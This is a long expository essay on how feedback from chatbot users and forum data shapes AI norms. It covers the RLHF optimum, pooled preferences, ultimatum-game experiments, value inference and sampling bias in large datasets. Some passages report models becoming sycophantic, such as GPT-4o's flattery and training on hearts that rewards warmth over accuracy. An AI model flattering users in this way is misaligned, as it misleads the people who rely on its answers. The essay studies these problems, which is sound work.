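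The chatbot's own training exaggerates the split. This training maximises the score minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. At the optimum, the probability of each answer is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the weight of the penalty, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If both answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the odds in favour of the deferential answer become exp(0.405/0.1), which is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the chatbot gives that answer about 98% of the time. DPO has the same optimum, although it never calculates the scores separately.

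With a penalty weight of 1, the chatbot would have kept the 60–40 split, and with 0.5 it would give the deferential answer 69% of the time. Even if the starting model had favoured frank answers by nine to one, a weight of 0.1 would bring the deferential answer up to about 86%. Developers normally stop training before the model reaches this optimum, so real chatbots will be less extreme. Still, the people whose reactions produced the 60–40 split had no influence on the penalty weight, which can affect the chatbot's answers more than the split does.

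### What pooling does to a minority

The 40% who preferred frankness might be a random mixture of people or the same people every time. The reward model can't distinguish these cases without a record of who reacted. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the model's input, such as their income, their mood or the instructions they followed.

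They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count. In a Borda election, voters rank all the candidates, and each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below them. For a chatbot, an answer's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to the other answers. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

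Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose one point of benefit when the answer mentions the grant, and 20% gain 20 points because they can now afford college. Mentioning it then benefits users by 3.2 points on average. But each comparison records only which answer the user preferred, so the answer that mentions the grant loses by 80 to 20. With the penalty weight of 0.1 and equal starting odds, the chatbot would mention the grant about once in a million answers.

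Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only data on which answer won can always recover the average benefit, however much data it has, because mild and strong preferences are recorded the same way. They add that ignoring intensity can be an advantage, because catering to a small group with extreme wishes could be dangerous.

With two answers, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote, but a third answer can change the result. Suppose 60 users like a deferential answer best, then a frank one, then a rude one. The other 40 are tired of flattery, so they like the frank answer best, then the rude one, then the deferential one. The deferential answer beats each of the others 60% of the time. The frank answer beats the deferential one 40% of the time and the rude one every time, for an average of 70%, so it comes first. If the collector never includes rude answers in the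 comparisons, the deferential answer wins, even though the users' preferences are the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied hidden context in a real dataset. Annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward model's training data didn't show which criterion they had used. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness half preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both halves.

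Their remedy is to have the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the answer or judged it by different standards. When they scored answers by the low end of the range, the share fell to 13.4%, but accuracy in judging helpfulness also fell by two percentage points. Meta's method addresses the same problem with personas, which give the model some of the missing information about who is asking. This helps only people whose earlier conversations reveal what makes them different.

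### What the collector decides

The norm depends on which reactions the collector records as well as on how users react, because different reactions reward different behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with Meta's AI assistant that used heart reactions as the signal. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs-ups partly because hearts better predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. They labelled messages with a heart as 1 and all others as 0, so getting no reaction counted against a message.

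People often gave hearts at the end of a friendly conversation. Models trained to earn them became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the version that put the most weight on hearts, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and some conversations ended for no reason. The reward model also seemed poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. A company that relied on hearts alone would therefore reward warmth with little regard for accuracy.

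Someone also has to decide which reactions count as disapproval. One WildChat user asked what wearing a hood signified in a particular world, got an answer and then asked how that world's social classes saw it. Jin and colleagues give this as an example of a re-attempt with feedback, so their method treats the first answer as unsatisfactory. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same collection of logs but counts relevant follow-up questions as a sign of approval, so the question about social classes would probably count in the answer's favour. Jin and colleagues' reading encourages a chatbot to cover more in its first answer, while the *WildReward* reading encourages answers that prompt further questions.

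Filtering can reverse a norm with very few changes. Peng and colleagues noticed that users often complained when a chatbot refused a sensitive request, even if the refusal was right. They used a language model to find and correct such cases, which changed about 572 of 186,000 labels (roughly 0.3%). On requests that a chatbot should refuse, their smaller reward model preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time with the corrections and only 28.5% without them. But on harmless requests, it preferred the helpful answer 72.0% of the time with the corrections and 97.0% without them. Users had pushed for fewer refusals, and the researchers used another model to decide which of their complaints were legitimate.

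That decision is easy to defend when someone has asked for help with a crime, but harder when a filter removes people for being unusual. Jin and colleagues list signals "misaligned with common expectations" among the noise in their data. Some of these will be nonsense or abuse, but a reward model might not distinguish them from the signals of a user with rare but sincere wishes.

Developers also choose how much weight to give people's reactions. Han and colleagues combined the hearts, at different weights, with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. With a weight of 0.1, users gave 9.7% more hearts and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. With a weight of 0.3, they gave 28% more hearts and helpfulness fell by 16%. Safety scores fell in both cases. The researchers judged the lower weight to be a healthy balance, but they could not learn from the hearts how much helpfulness a user would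 give up for a warmer tone.

Before any of this, the developer chooses the texts and example answers that the model imitates, and these may matter more than the reactions. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small models whose developers had published every stage. After training on example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On a test of social flattery, one model's score rose from 52.9% to 83.9% with training on example answers, and preference training added only four more points.

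This counts against the common view that models flatter because people reward flattery. Reactions may still make a model more flattering, and OpenAI believes that users' clicks contributed to GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. The three models came from open projects, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that a company keeps training on users' reactions. If it does, a company that wants a less flattering chatbot should start with the example answers it selected.

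## Whether people who do not know they are training show their values

A chatbot user who complains that an essay is too short wants a longer essay and isn't thinking about what the complaint might teach a model. Some people would count that in favour of training on it. People may behave differently when they know that a machine is learning from them, acting as they would like the machine to act or as they would like to appear. If so, covertly harvested input could be a more accurate record of what people want than anything they would supply on request.

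This argument depends on three assumptions: people's actions reveal their preferences, their preferences are their values, and knowing about the training distorts how they act. Researchers have tested the third assumption most directly, by telling some people that they are training an AI and not telling others.

### Turning down money to train an AI

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. They split the money as proposed if the responder accepts, and neither gets anything otherwise. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but many people reject low ones.

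In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people each respond to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half presented as coming from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 players that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and reminded them during the game with a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 were told nothing about training.

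The players who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers, which the researchers defined as $1 to $3, and so gave up money. The groups did not detectably differ on offers of $4 to $6. It did not matter whether the offer came from an AI or a person.

These players could have rejected low offers to earn more later. If the AI learned that low offers get rejected, it might offer them more next time, when the bonus would also be three times as large. To test this, Treiman and colleagues ran a second experiment and added a group of 107 people who trained an AI that only other participants would face. Another 127 trained an AI for themselves, and a control group of 101 heard nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and the researchers found no difference between the two. This time the trainers also accepted fewer fair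 offers, mainly because they rejected more offers of $4. Some of them may have considered $4 unfair, although the researchers counted it as fair.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. People gave up money to train the AI towards fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit. According to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, the researchers still found the effect when they removed the webcam picture in one version to make players feel less watched.

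Players came back two or three days later for another session. The researchers told them that their choices would no longer train an AI, but those who had trained one before went on rejecting unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. If they are right, telling people about training can change how they act even after the training stops.

In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), the same researchers reversed the AI's role. Over three experiments, some players trained an AI to respond to proposals that they or other participants would make later. Players who expected to make proposals to the AI had a selfish reason to accept every offer, because they would earn money immediately and train the AI to accept low offers later. Players rejected unfair offers anyway, which the researchers take as a sign that players relied more on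 intuition than on deliberation. But a person can also reject unfair offers on principle after careful thought. The experiments are better evidence of whether people were calculating their own gain than of how hard they were thinking.

### Why the players changed their behaviour

Players may just have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers without thinking about the future. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, raises this possibility in *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, WashU's announcement of the 2024 study. The researchers had not asked players about their motives, so the results don't necessarily show that people want AI to be fair and will pay for it. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes a variation in which players learned that nobody in the study would ever meet the AI they trained. The results were much the same, so a wish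 to help later players can't explain the behavior in that version.

Players also gave up little money by rejecting unfair offers. In the 2023 experiments, they received a bonus of 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. Rejecting a $2 offer therefore cost ten cents if that round was chosen. The chance of that was 1 in 24, so the average cost was less than half a cent. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more at stake, and note that people are more likely to accept unfair offers when the sums are larger.

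People may also reject unfair offers because somebody is watching. *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* reports on modified versions of the ultimatum game in which the researchers offered players 2 yuan out of 10. When neither the proposer nor the experimenter would know a player's choice, 31.3% of players rejected the offer. When at least one of them would know, between 52.6% and 59.2% rejected it, depending on the condition.

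The people in Treiman's control group also knew that researchers were recording their choices. In this respect they resembled chatbot users who know that a company keeps their chats but not that it trains on them. The experiments compared the control group with people who knew about the training, so we can't learn from the experiments how either group would behave if nobody were recording anything.

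Another worry about such experiments, that players guess what the researchers hope to find and act accordingly, may be less serious than it sounds. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the results.

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, found less concern for strangers in a different game. In an online experiment, 161 students each chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money with a partner who had no say. All the students knew that an algorithm would learn from these choices and then make one more division on their behalf. Some also learned that their choices would help train the algorithm for a later pair of participants, but they chose the selfish option 71% of the time, compared with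 70% among students whose choices affected no later pair.

Other students, who were to receive half of what the later decider earned, were selfish 73% of the time. The figure fell to 59% when they had an even chance of being paid according to the later partner's earnings instead. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that the students took responsibility for the algorithm's later decisions only when those decisions could hurt them. This counts against the idea that people will generally make sacrifices to teach an algorithm to treat strangers well. It does not contradict the finding that knowing about the training changes behaviour, because everyone in this experiment knew about it.

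People can also do worse at a task when they know they are being observed. In the experiment in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), some participants were told that a member of the research team would review how they used an AI's advice. When the advice differed from their first answer, they followed it 6.9 percentage points less often than the control group, which followed it 79% of the time. They also got fewer answers right, although their pay depended only on how well they did. A model trained on their choices would learn to follow good advice less often because these people didn't want to look dependent on a machine.

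Knowing that they are training an AI can therefore change what people do, and the effect depends on the task and on who they think is watching. The ultimatum game experiments on training all come from one research group, and the 2023 ones used online participants playing for pennies. The results may also not hold in other countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, while people in Japan cooperated equally with both.

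### A machine that learns to offer two dollars

A small change in responders' behaviour can reverse what a model learns. Suppose an AI plays the proposer, can offer either $2 or $5 out of $10, and learns to make whichever offer earns it more money. In this invented example, people who don't know they are training it accept 70% of $2 offers and 98% of $5 offers. The AI keeps $8 when they accept $2, so that offer earns it 0.70 × $8 = $5.60 on average. Offering $5 earns it 0.98 × $5 = $4.90 on average, so it learns to offer $2.

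Now suppose that people know about the training and accept $2 only 55% of the time, while still accepting $5 98% of the time. The low offer now earns the AI 0.55 × $8 = $4.40 on average, less than the $4.90 from offering $5, so it learns to split the money evenly. It makes this switch when acceptance of the low offer falls below 61.25%. The AI ends up following one of two very different norms, even though the calculation doesn't include fairness.

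If only some responders know they are training the AI, it learns from the average of everyone's responses. With these numbers, more than 58% would have to know before the AI switched from offering $2 to offering an even split. If the share who knew were 35.8%, as in Grosse and Ebert's survey of British chatbot users, offering $2 would still earn the AI about $5.17. So it would make the low offer to everyone, including people who had turned down money to teach it to split evenly.

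Real responders may reject low offers more often than the invented ones do. *Neural mechanisms underlying social conformity in an ultimatum game* cites earlier research in which people rejected offers of around 20% about half the time. At that rate, the low offer would earn only $4.00 on average, and the AI would learn to split evenly without anyone trying to teach it.

Chatbots also do not get their behaviour from this one kind of calculation. In *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found that some language models play the ultimatum game much as a purely self-interested player would, while others play more like people. Some models offer the other player more than half. The example fits best where a company trains a system on what people will put up with, such as a price or a waiting time, and rewards it for the result.

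### People who don't know about the training also perform

People who don't know they are training a model may still be performing for an audience. A forum user writes for other forum users, and may be harsher or funnier there than at home. Players of the ESP Game typed what they expected a stranger to type. A model trained on their words would learn from a performance meant for other people.

Many people also try to manage the algorithms they do know about. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes an experiment that used a custom-built music player to test whether people change their behaviour to influence later recommendations. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they do this in everyday life. Some said they ignore things they like so that the algorithm doesn't show them too much of the same. Lauren Treiman told a reporter that she swipes quickly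 past videos for a similar reason, and that this habit gave her the idea for the experiments.

If a company later uses such a record to train a different model, the input is covertly harvested, because the listener who skipped a favourite song did not know this would happen. But the listener skipped the song to influence the recommendation system, so a collector who treats the skip as a spontaneous sign of dislike will wrongly conclude that the listener dislikes the song.

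### The same behaviour fits opposite values

Even if people had no audience of any kind, we would still have to infer their values from their behaviour. Suppose a woman accepts $2 out of $10. She may have wanted the money and chosen sensibly, or she may care more about fairness but have given in to temptation. She could also want as little money as possible and always do the opposite of what would serve her. That last explanation is absurd, but her behaviour alone doesn't rule it out.

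Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is general. They describe a person with three mathematical objects. The reward function R records how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner p is the process that turns those values into behaviour, including every bias and mistake. The policy π is the resulting behaviour, a full list of what the person does in every situation. The three are related by:

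p(R) = π

An observer sees only a person's behaviour, π, and has to infer both their planner, p, and their reward function, R. For any reward function, there is a planner that produces the observed behaviour, because a planner can ignore the person's values and output π. The observer therefore can't rule out any reward function, just as someone who knows only that two numbers add up to ten can't say what the first one is. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer can predict everything the person will do, so collecting more data doesn't help.

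Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce an explanation, and find that some of the simplest explanations are useless. In one, the person values nothing and just follows the list, and in another, the person values doing exactly what is on the list and does it perfectly. Both need only the list and a few extra lines of code.

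Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour can't even distinguish their values from the exact opposite. Any plausible pair of planner and reward function has a counterpart in which all the values are reversed and the planner reverses whatever values it receives before acting on them. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is hardly any longer. In the ultimatum game, a woman who likes money and is fairly good at getting it would behave the same way as one who hates money and is equally bad at avoiding it.

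A realistic explanation would probably be longer than the useless ones, since it would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim about length but do not prove it. The results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the right explanation is the shortest.

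They conclude that inferring values from behaviour requires "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. They compare this to David Hume's point that no description of how things are tells us how they ought to be. People judge one another's mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share many such assumptions. It is obvious, for example, that the owner of the stained coat wanted a better answer, not a worse one.

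The assumptions matter more when people disagree about what counts as a mistake. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people usually choose the answer they value more and sometimes err at random. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that such methods go wrong when people repeatedly make the same mistake. If users tend to press thumbs-up for flattery and regret it later, the formula counts the flattery as something they value. Peng and colleagues instead assumed that users who had complained about justified refusals were wrong to complain, and corrected their labels. The collector has to make some such assumption, whether or not the contributors know about the training.

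### Wanting something and thinking it right

Even if we were sure that the woman preferred $2 to nothing, we wouldn't know whether she thought it was fair for the proposer to keep $8. She could take the money, resent the proposer and vote for a rule against such offers. An AI can learn from her choice what she will accept, but it can learn little about what she thinks is fair, which it would need in order to divide money between other people.

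People can also prefer things that are bad for them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) summarises research in which people trusted and preferred an AI that agreed with them, even when its advice made them less inclined to act constructively. In the paper's own experiment, an AI tried to change how participants ranked a set of options. When it adapted its arguments to each participant's context, participants moved closer to the ranking it had been assigned, but the researchers detected no change in how they rated the AI. A company that treated the final rankings as the participants' preferences would have recorded opinions that its own product had just changed, and the participants' ratings of the AI would not have revealed this.

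How people treat a chatbot may also differ from how they think people should be treated. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that, in all five games tested, participants made choices that led to lower payoffs when dealing with an AI than with a human. Treiman and colleagues found no such difference in their ultimatum games, possibly because their players saw only a plain silhouette of each partner. Where the difference exists, a chat log records how people behave towards machines, and someone who orders a chatbot about may not want it to speak to other people in that tone.

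### Showing and doing

So far, awareness has looked like a source of distortion. It can also make a person's behaviour easier to understand. Suppose you are cooking chicken while a beginner watches. Alone, you might wash your hands without fuss, but for the beginner's benefit you might wash them slowly and in plain view to make clear that raw chicken is dangerous. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, use this example to explain how people act when they want somebody to learn from them. (The lead researcher is Mark Ho, not the Chien-Ju Ho who works with Treiman.)

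In their model, an observer sees someone's path and uses it to infer where that person wants to go. A person who is merely doing the task tends to choose an efficient path. A person who is showing it chooses paths according to how well they would reveal the goal:

P(show path | goal) ∝ P(observer infers goal | path)^α

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a higher α means that the person tries harder to be clear.

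Suppose an observer considers two goals, A and B, equally likely. Both the north path and the south path lead to A equally well, so people heading for A are equally likely to take either. People heading for B take the north path 40% of the time, the south path 10% of the time, and another way otherwise. If the observer sees someone on the north path, they will put the chance of A at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%. For the south path it is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. Because the south path is better evidence for A, someone who wants to show that their goal is A will take it 60% of the time with α at 1, and about 88% of the time with α at 5.

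Ho and colleagues recruited people online and compared how they acted when doing a task and when showing it to someone else. In one experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others earned one if a partner could learn the goal from watching them. For two of the goals, people showing the task took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 times for people just doing it.

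A second experiment used coloured tiles, some of which deducted points. Those who were showing went out of their way to cross harmless coloured tiles and sometimes went back and forth over them. They revisited places 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those simply doing the task. The researchers then gave both sets of paths to a standard learning algorithm. It estimated the tiles' values more accurately from showing than from doing, even though such algorithms are normally designed on the assumption that people are simply doing the task.

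People who do not know they are training a model may behave sincerely and still tell the collector very little about their values. Chat logs record a lot of what users do, but little of it is meant to show what they prefer. A user who gets a good answer and closes the window leaves the same record as one who has given up. A user who knew that a model was learning, and cared, might write that the short version was better and the joke was unwelcome.

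A collector often can't tell whether people are teaching or just acting as they normally would. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that a robot that shares a person's goal is safer taking the person's behaviour literally than assuming that the person is teaching. A collector that assumes teaching might mistake users' silence about a chatbot's tone for deliberate approval, when the users just hadn't thought about it.

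The experiments by Ho and colleagues also did not test the hardest part of the problem, because participants knew which goal or tiles were worth points and so had a definite answer to communicate. Chatbot users are not given a list of their own values to demonstrate.

### Which answer to count

Suppose the same woman accepts $2 when she knows nothing about training and rejects it when she believes she is teaching an AI. Someone who favours harvested input will say that accepting the money shows her real values, because she did it without trying to influence a machine. This is a good reason to predict her next choice from the one she made unaware. Some tasks also require such predictions. Treiman gives the example of a self-driving car in St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights. People who knew they were training the car might drive with unusual care, and a car that learned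 to drive perfectly from them could be dangerous among people who don't drive that way.

But the woman who took $2 was deciding about her own money, not how a machine should divide money among thousands of other people. When she rejects the offer as a teacher, she is at least responding to something close to that question. People often hold a rule to a stricter standard than a single choice of their own, without being insincere. For example, a parent who swears in the car may not want the children to learn to swear.

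The players who went on rejecting unfair offers after the training had ended give this view some support. If they had only been performing for the AI, they should have stopped. But Treiman and colleagues attribute the persistence to habit, and people can acquire habits they don't endorse. The teaching response has other weaknesses as evidence of values. It cost the players almost nothing, they may have wanted to look fair, and some people who learn they are training an AI will try to sabotage it.

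The teaching response is still the better evidence for a model's norms because it concerns how the machine should behave, while the unaware response is better evidence of what people will tolerate. A company that trains a model on what people tolerate and then calls the result their values makes the same mistake as the AI that learned to offer $2. When the two responses differ, the company could show people both and ask which one they stand by, which would mean telling them about the training.

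## Whose input is in the data and how much it counts

Even if every reaction to a chatbot showed exactly what a person valued, the model could still learn a lopsided set of norms, because some people supply thousands of reactions and most supply none. How much that matters depends on whose values the model should reflect.

### Whom the data should match

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to write to a tenant who is behind on the rent. The landlord can ask for a firmer tone or press thumbs-up, but the tenant can't do either. If the data should represent the chatbot's users, the company needs the landlord's reactions, but if it should represent everyone the chatbot affects, the company needs the tenant's too.

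Matching the data to the model's users is reasonable when a norm concerns only them, such as how long an answer should be. It is harder to defend for norms about treating other people, since a landlord and a tenant may disagree about whether a letter between them is fair. The broadest group to match is everyone, including people who have never used a chatbot. This suits questions on which a model could influence a whole society, such as how to describe a war, but a company can't harvest input from people who don't use its product.

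Data can also represent a population accurately on one question but not on another. The American polling organisation Pew Research Center (2026) found that between 61% and 65% of every age group think AI is advancing too quickly, so a dataset full of twenty-year-olds would get that opinion about right. But *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026) reports that women are more sceptical than men about AI's impact on their lives, so data mostly from men would overstate people's enthusiasm for AI.

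### Who gets into the chat logs

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), so roughly seven people in eight do not. Even in the United States, use varies widely with age. In February 2026, 44% of American adults used ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The share was 61% among adults under 30, 55% among those 30 to 49, 37% among those 50 to 64, and 19% among those 65 and over.

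Richer households are also more likely to use AI. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) summarises a Census Bureau survey from June 2025. In households earning under $25,000, 40.2% of people said that they or someone they lived with had recently used AI, compared with 76.7% in households earning $150,000 or more. A chatbot may therefore learn how to talk about debt mostly from people with few debt worries.

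Language limits who influences a model more than it limits who uses ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. But whoever collects the conversations decides which ones to train on, and Jin and colleagues kept only those in English.

OpenAI trains on chats from personal accounts, free or paid, unless the user opts out, but it does not train on business customers' chats by default. A nurse's question about how to break bad news to a family can become training data if asked from a personal account, but normally can't if asked from the hospital's account. A model may therefore learn less from people working under their employers' professional standards.

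People who change the default setting to opt out of training are also missing from the data. Only people who know about the training can choose to opt out. Those who opt out probably care more about privacy than those who don't, so a company that trains on everyone else's chats will tend to learn about privacy from people who care less about it.

Most of the people who remain rarely press a button or offer praise, as Meta's heart reactions and the WildChat logs showed. If people mostly press a button when they are delighted or furious, mild opinions will be missing from the data.

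Finally, people who send more messages supply more of the data. Suppose 90 people send a chatbot one message a day and ten people send 20 each. The ten supply 200 of the 290 messages, or 69%. Park reports that American men and women are equally likely to use chatbots but that men use them more often, so men would have more influence on a model that learned equally from every message. Longer-term users would also have more influence, since OpenAI found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

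Young people also send many of the messages. In an OpenAI study of 1.5 million conversations from 2025, adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages from users who had stated their age, Quartz reported. Older users' share has grown since then, but people under 35 still sent the most messages in early 2026, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026).

A collector can reduce the influence of heavy users by limiting how much data it takes from each person. For example, Jin and colleagues dropped anyone with more than 100 conversations. Imbalances in old data are harder to fix. When ChatGPT came out, about 80% of its users had typically masculine first names. People with typically feminine names now make up more than half of the users whose gender OpenAI can guess, but any reactions it kept from the first months came mostly from men.

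### Who is on the forums

Researchers have used moral verdicts and upvotes from Reddit for training. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,022 American adults in the first half of 2025 and found that 26% used the site, with men more likely to use it than women. A few weeks later, the polling company Verasight put overall use at 45% in *Fewer than half of Americans use Reddit*.

Verasight gives a margin of error of 3.1 points, so chance can't explain a gap of 19 points, but recruitment might. Pew drew its sample from postal addresses and let people answer online, by post or by phone. Verasight recruited some of its panel through online advertising, and people who respond to that may be more likely to use Reddit. Both pollsters adjusted their results to match the country's mix of gender, race and education.

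Both figures include people who only read Reddit and so contribute nothing to a dataset of verdicts or upvotes. The contributors are a smaller and possibly quite different group. We know even less about the voters than about the writers, because Reddit shows a comment's score but not who voted. We can't tell whether 40 upvotes came from students, pensioners or people who vote on everything.

### How a small imbalance can undo a huge dataset

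It is tempting to think that 100 million contributors must give a good picture of a billion people, even if the mix is slightly off. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how wrong this can be. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, proves that:

average in the data − average in the population = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of people's views, which measures how much they differ. The data defect correlation, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the data and holding the view. It is zero if people who hold the view are as likely to be in the data as people who don't.

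Let f be the share of the population in the data. Let R be 1 for people in the data and 0 otherwise, and let G be 1 for people who hold the view and 0 otherwise. The share of people in the data who hold the view is the population average of R × G, divided by f. Subtracting the share of the whole population who hold it leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so the difference equals the correlation of R and G × the standard deviation of G × √((1 − f)/f).

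This is algebra, so it holds for any dataset, however it was collected. But it assumes that the data records people's views correctly, which is doubtful when a collector has to guess what a rephrased question meant.

Suppose that in a population of a billion, half prefer frank answers to deferential ones, and 100 million people are in the data. Then f is 0.1, √((1 − f)/f) is 3, and σ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.01, the error is 0.01 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.015, so 51.5% of the contributors prefer frankness instead of 50%. A small difference in inclusion is enough to produce this error, with 10.3% of the people who prefer frankness in the data and 9.7% of the others.

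A simple random sample of n people has a typical error of about σ/√n. Setting this equal to the error in Meng's formula gives the size of the random sample that would do equally well:

n = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

With ρ at 0.01, this is 0.1/(0.9 × 0.0001), or about 1,100 people.

| Correlation (ρ) | Share of people preferring frankness who are in the data | Share of the others who are in the data | Apparent support for frankness | Equally accurate random sample |
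|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 10.15% | 9.85% | 50.75% | about 4,400 |
| 0.01 | 10.3% | 9.7% | 51.5% | about 1,100 |
| 0.05 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 57.5% | about 44 |

Collecting more data helps, but reducing the imbalance, measured by ρ, helps more. If ρ is 0.01, doubling the contributors from 100 million to 200 million makes the data as accurate as a random sample of 2,500 people. Halving ρ while keeping the original 100 million makes the data as accurate as a random sample of about 4,400.

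The size of the dataset also hides the problem. Anyone who treated the 100 million as a random sample would calculate a margin of error of about 0.01 percentage points, but the true error is 1.5 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

The choice of population also matters. If the data are meant to represent all eight billion people in the world and ρ is still 0.01, the same 100 million contributors are only as informative as a random sample of about 127 people.

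Heavy users can increase the error. Meng's version of the formula for data in which some people count more than others applies if we count each person once per message. Suppose the standard deviation of contributors' message counts is twice the average. The square root in the formula then rises from 3 to 7. If the correlation, which now accounts for how much each person sends, is still 0.01, the data is about as accurate as a random sample of 200 people instead of 1,100.

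A chatbot's training can exaggerate such an error, as it did the 60–40 split earlier. With the same penalty weight of 0.1 and equal starting odds, a chatbot trained on the 57.5% figure would give the frank answer about 95% of the time, although the population is evenly divided.

### How large the correlation is in practice

Nobody can calculate ρ from the data alone, because the data doesn't include the people who were left out. The calculation needs an outside figure for comparison, such as an election result. Meng compared a large survey with the 2016 US presidential election and got a ρ of about −0.005 for Donald Trump's voters, who were slightly less likely to report their choice. At that level, an estimate based on answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

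The same problem appeared eight years later in a 2024 election poll, examined in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026). The poll's errors for Trump were within the expected range in small states such as Vermont and Wyoming, but were more than ten times the standard error in California and Texas, which had the biggest samples.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. One survey recruited people through Facebook and got about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it overestimated the share vaccinated by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high, and an Axios-Ipsos poll with about 1,000 responses per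 round was off by 4.2 points. In April, the Facebook survey's estimate was about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people.

The Facebook survey overestimated vaccination partly because it included too few people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated. But the Census Bureau adjusted its results for education and race, and they were still more than ten points too high in late May.

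Bradley and colleagues also adjusted one round of the Axios-Ipsos poll only for age and gender, much as the Facebook survey had done. The poll then overestimated vaccination by two points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period, so how Ipsos recruited people mattered more than how the results were adjusted. Ipsos recruits by post and gives tablets and internet access to people who are offline. That round included only 21 such people, but leaving them out raised the vaccination estimate by half a point.

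*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply in defence of the Facebook survey, accepts that the survey overestimated vaccination but argues that its purpose was to spot local changes quickly, such as a sudden rise in symptoms, which requires many responses. Similarly, a company might notice from chat logs that complaints about preachy answers had doubled in a week, even if it couldn't tell how many people in the world find the chatbot preachy. But trends can be wrong too, since Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

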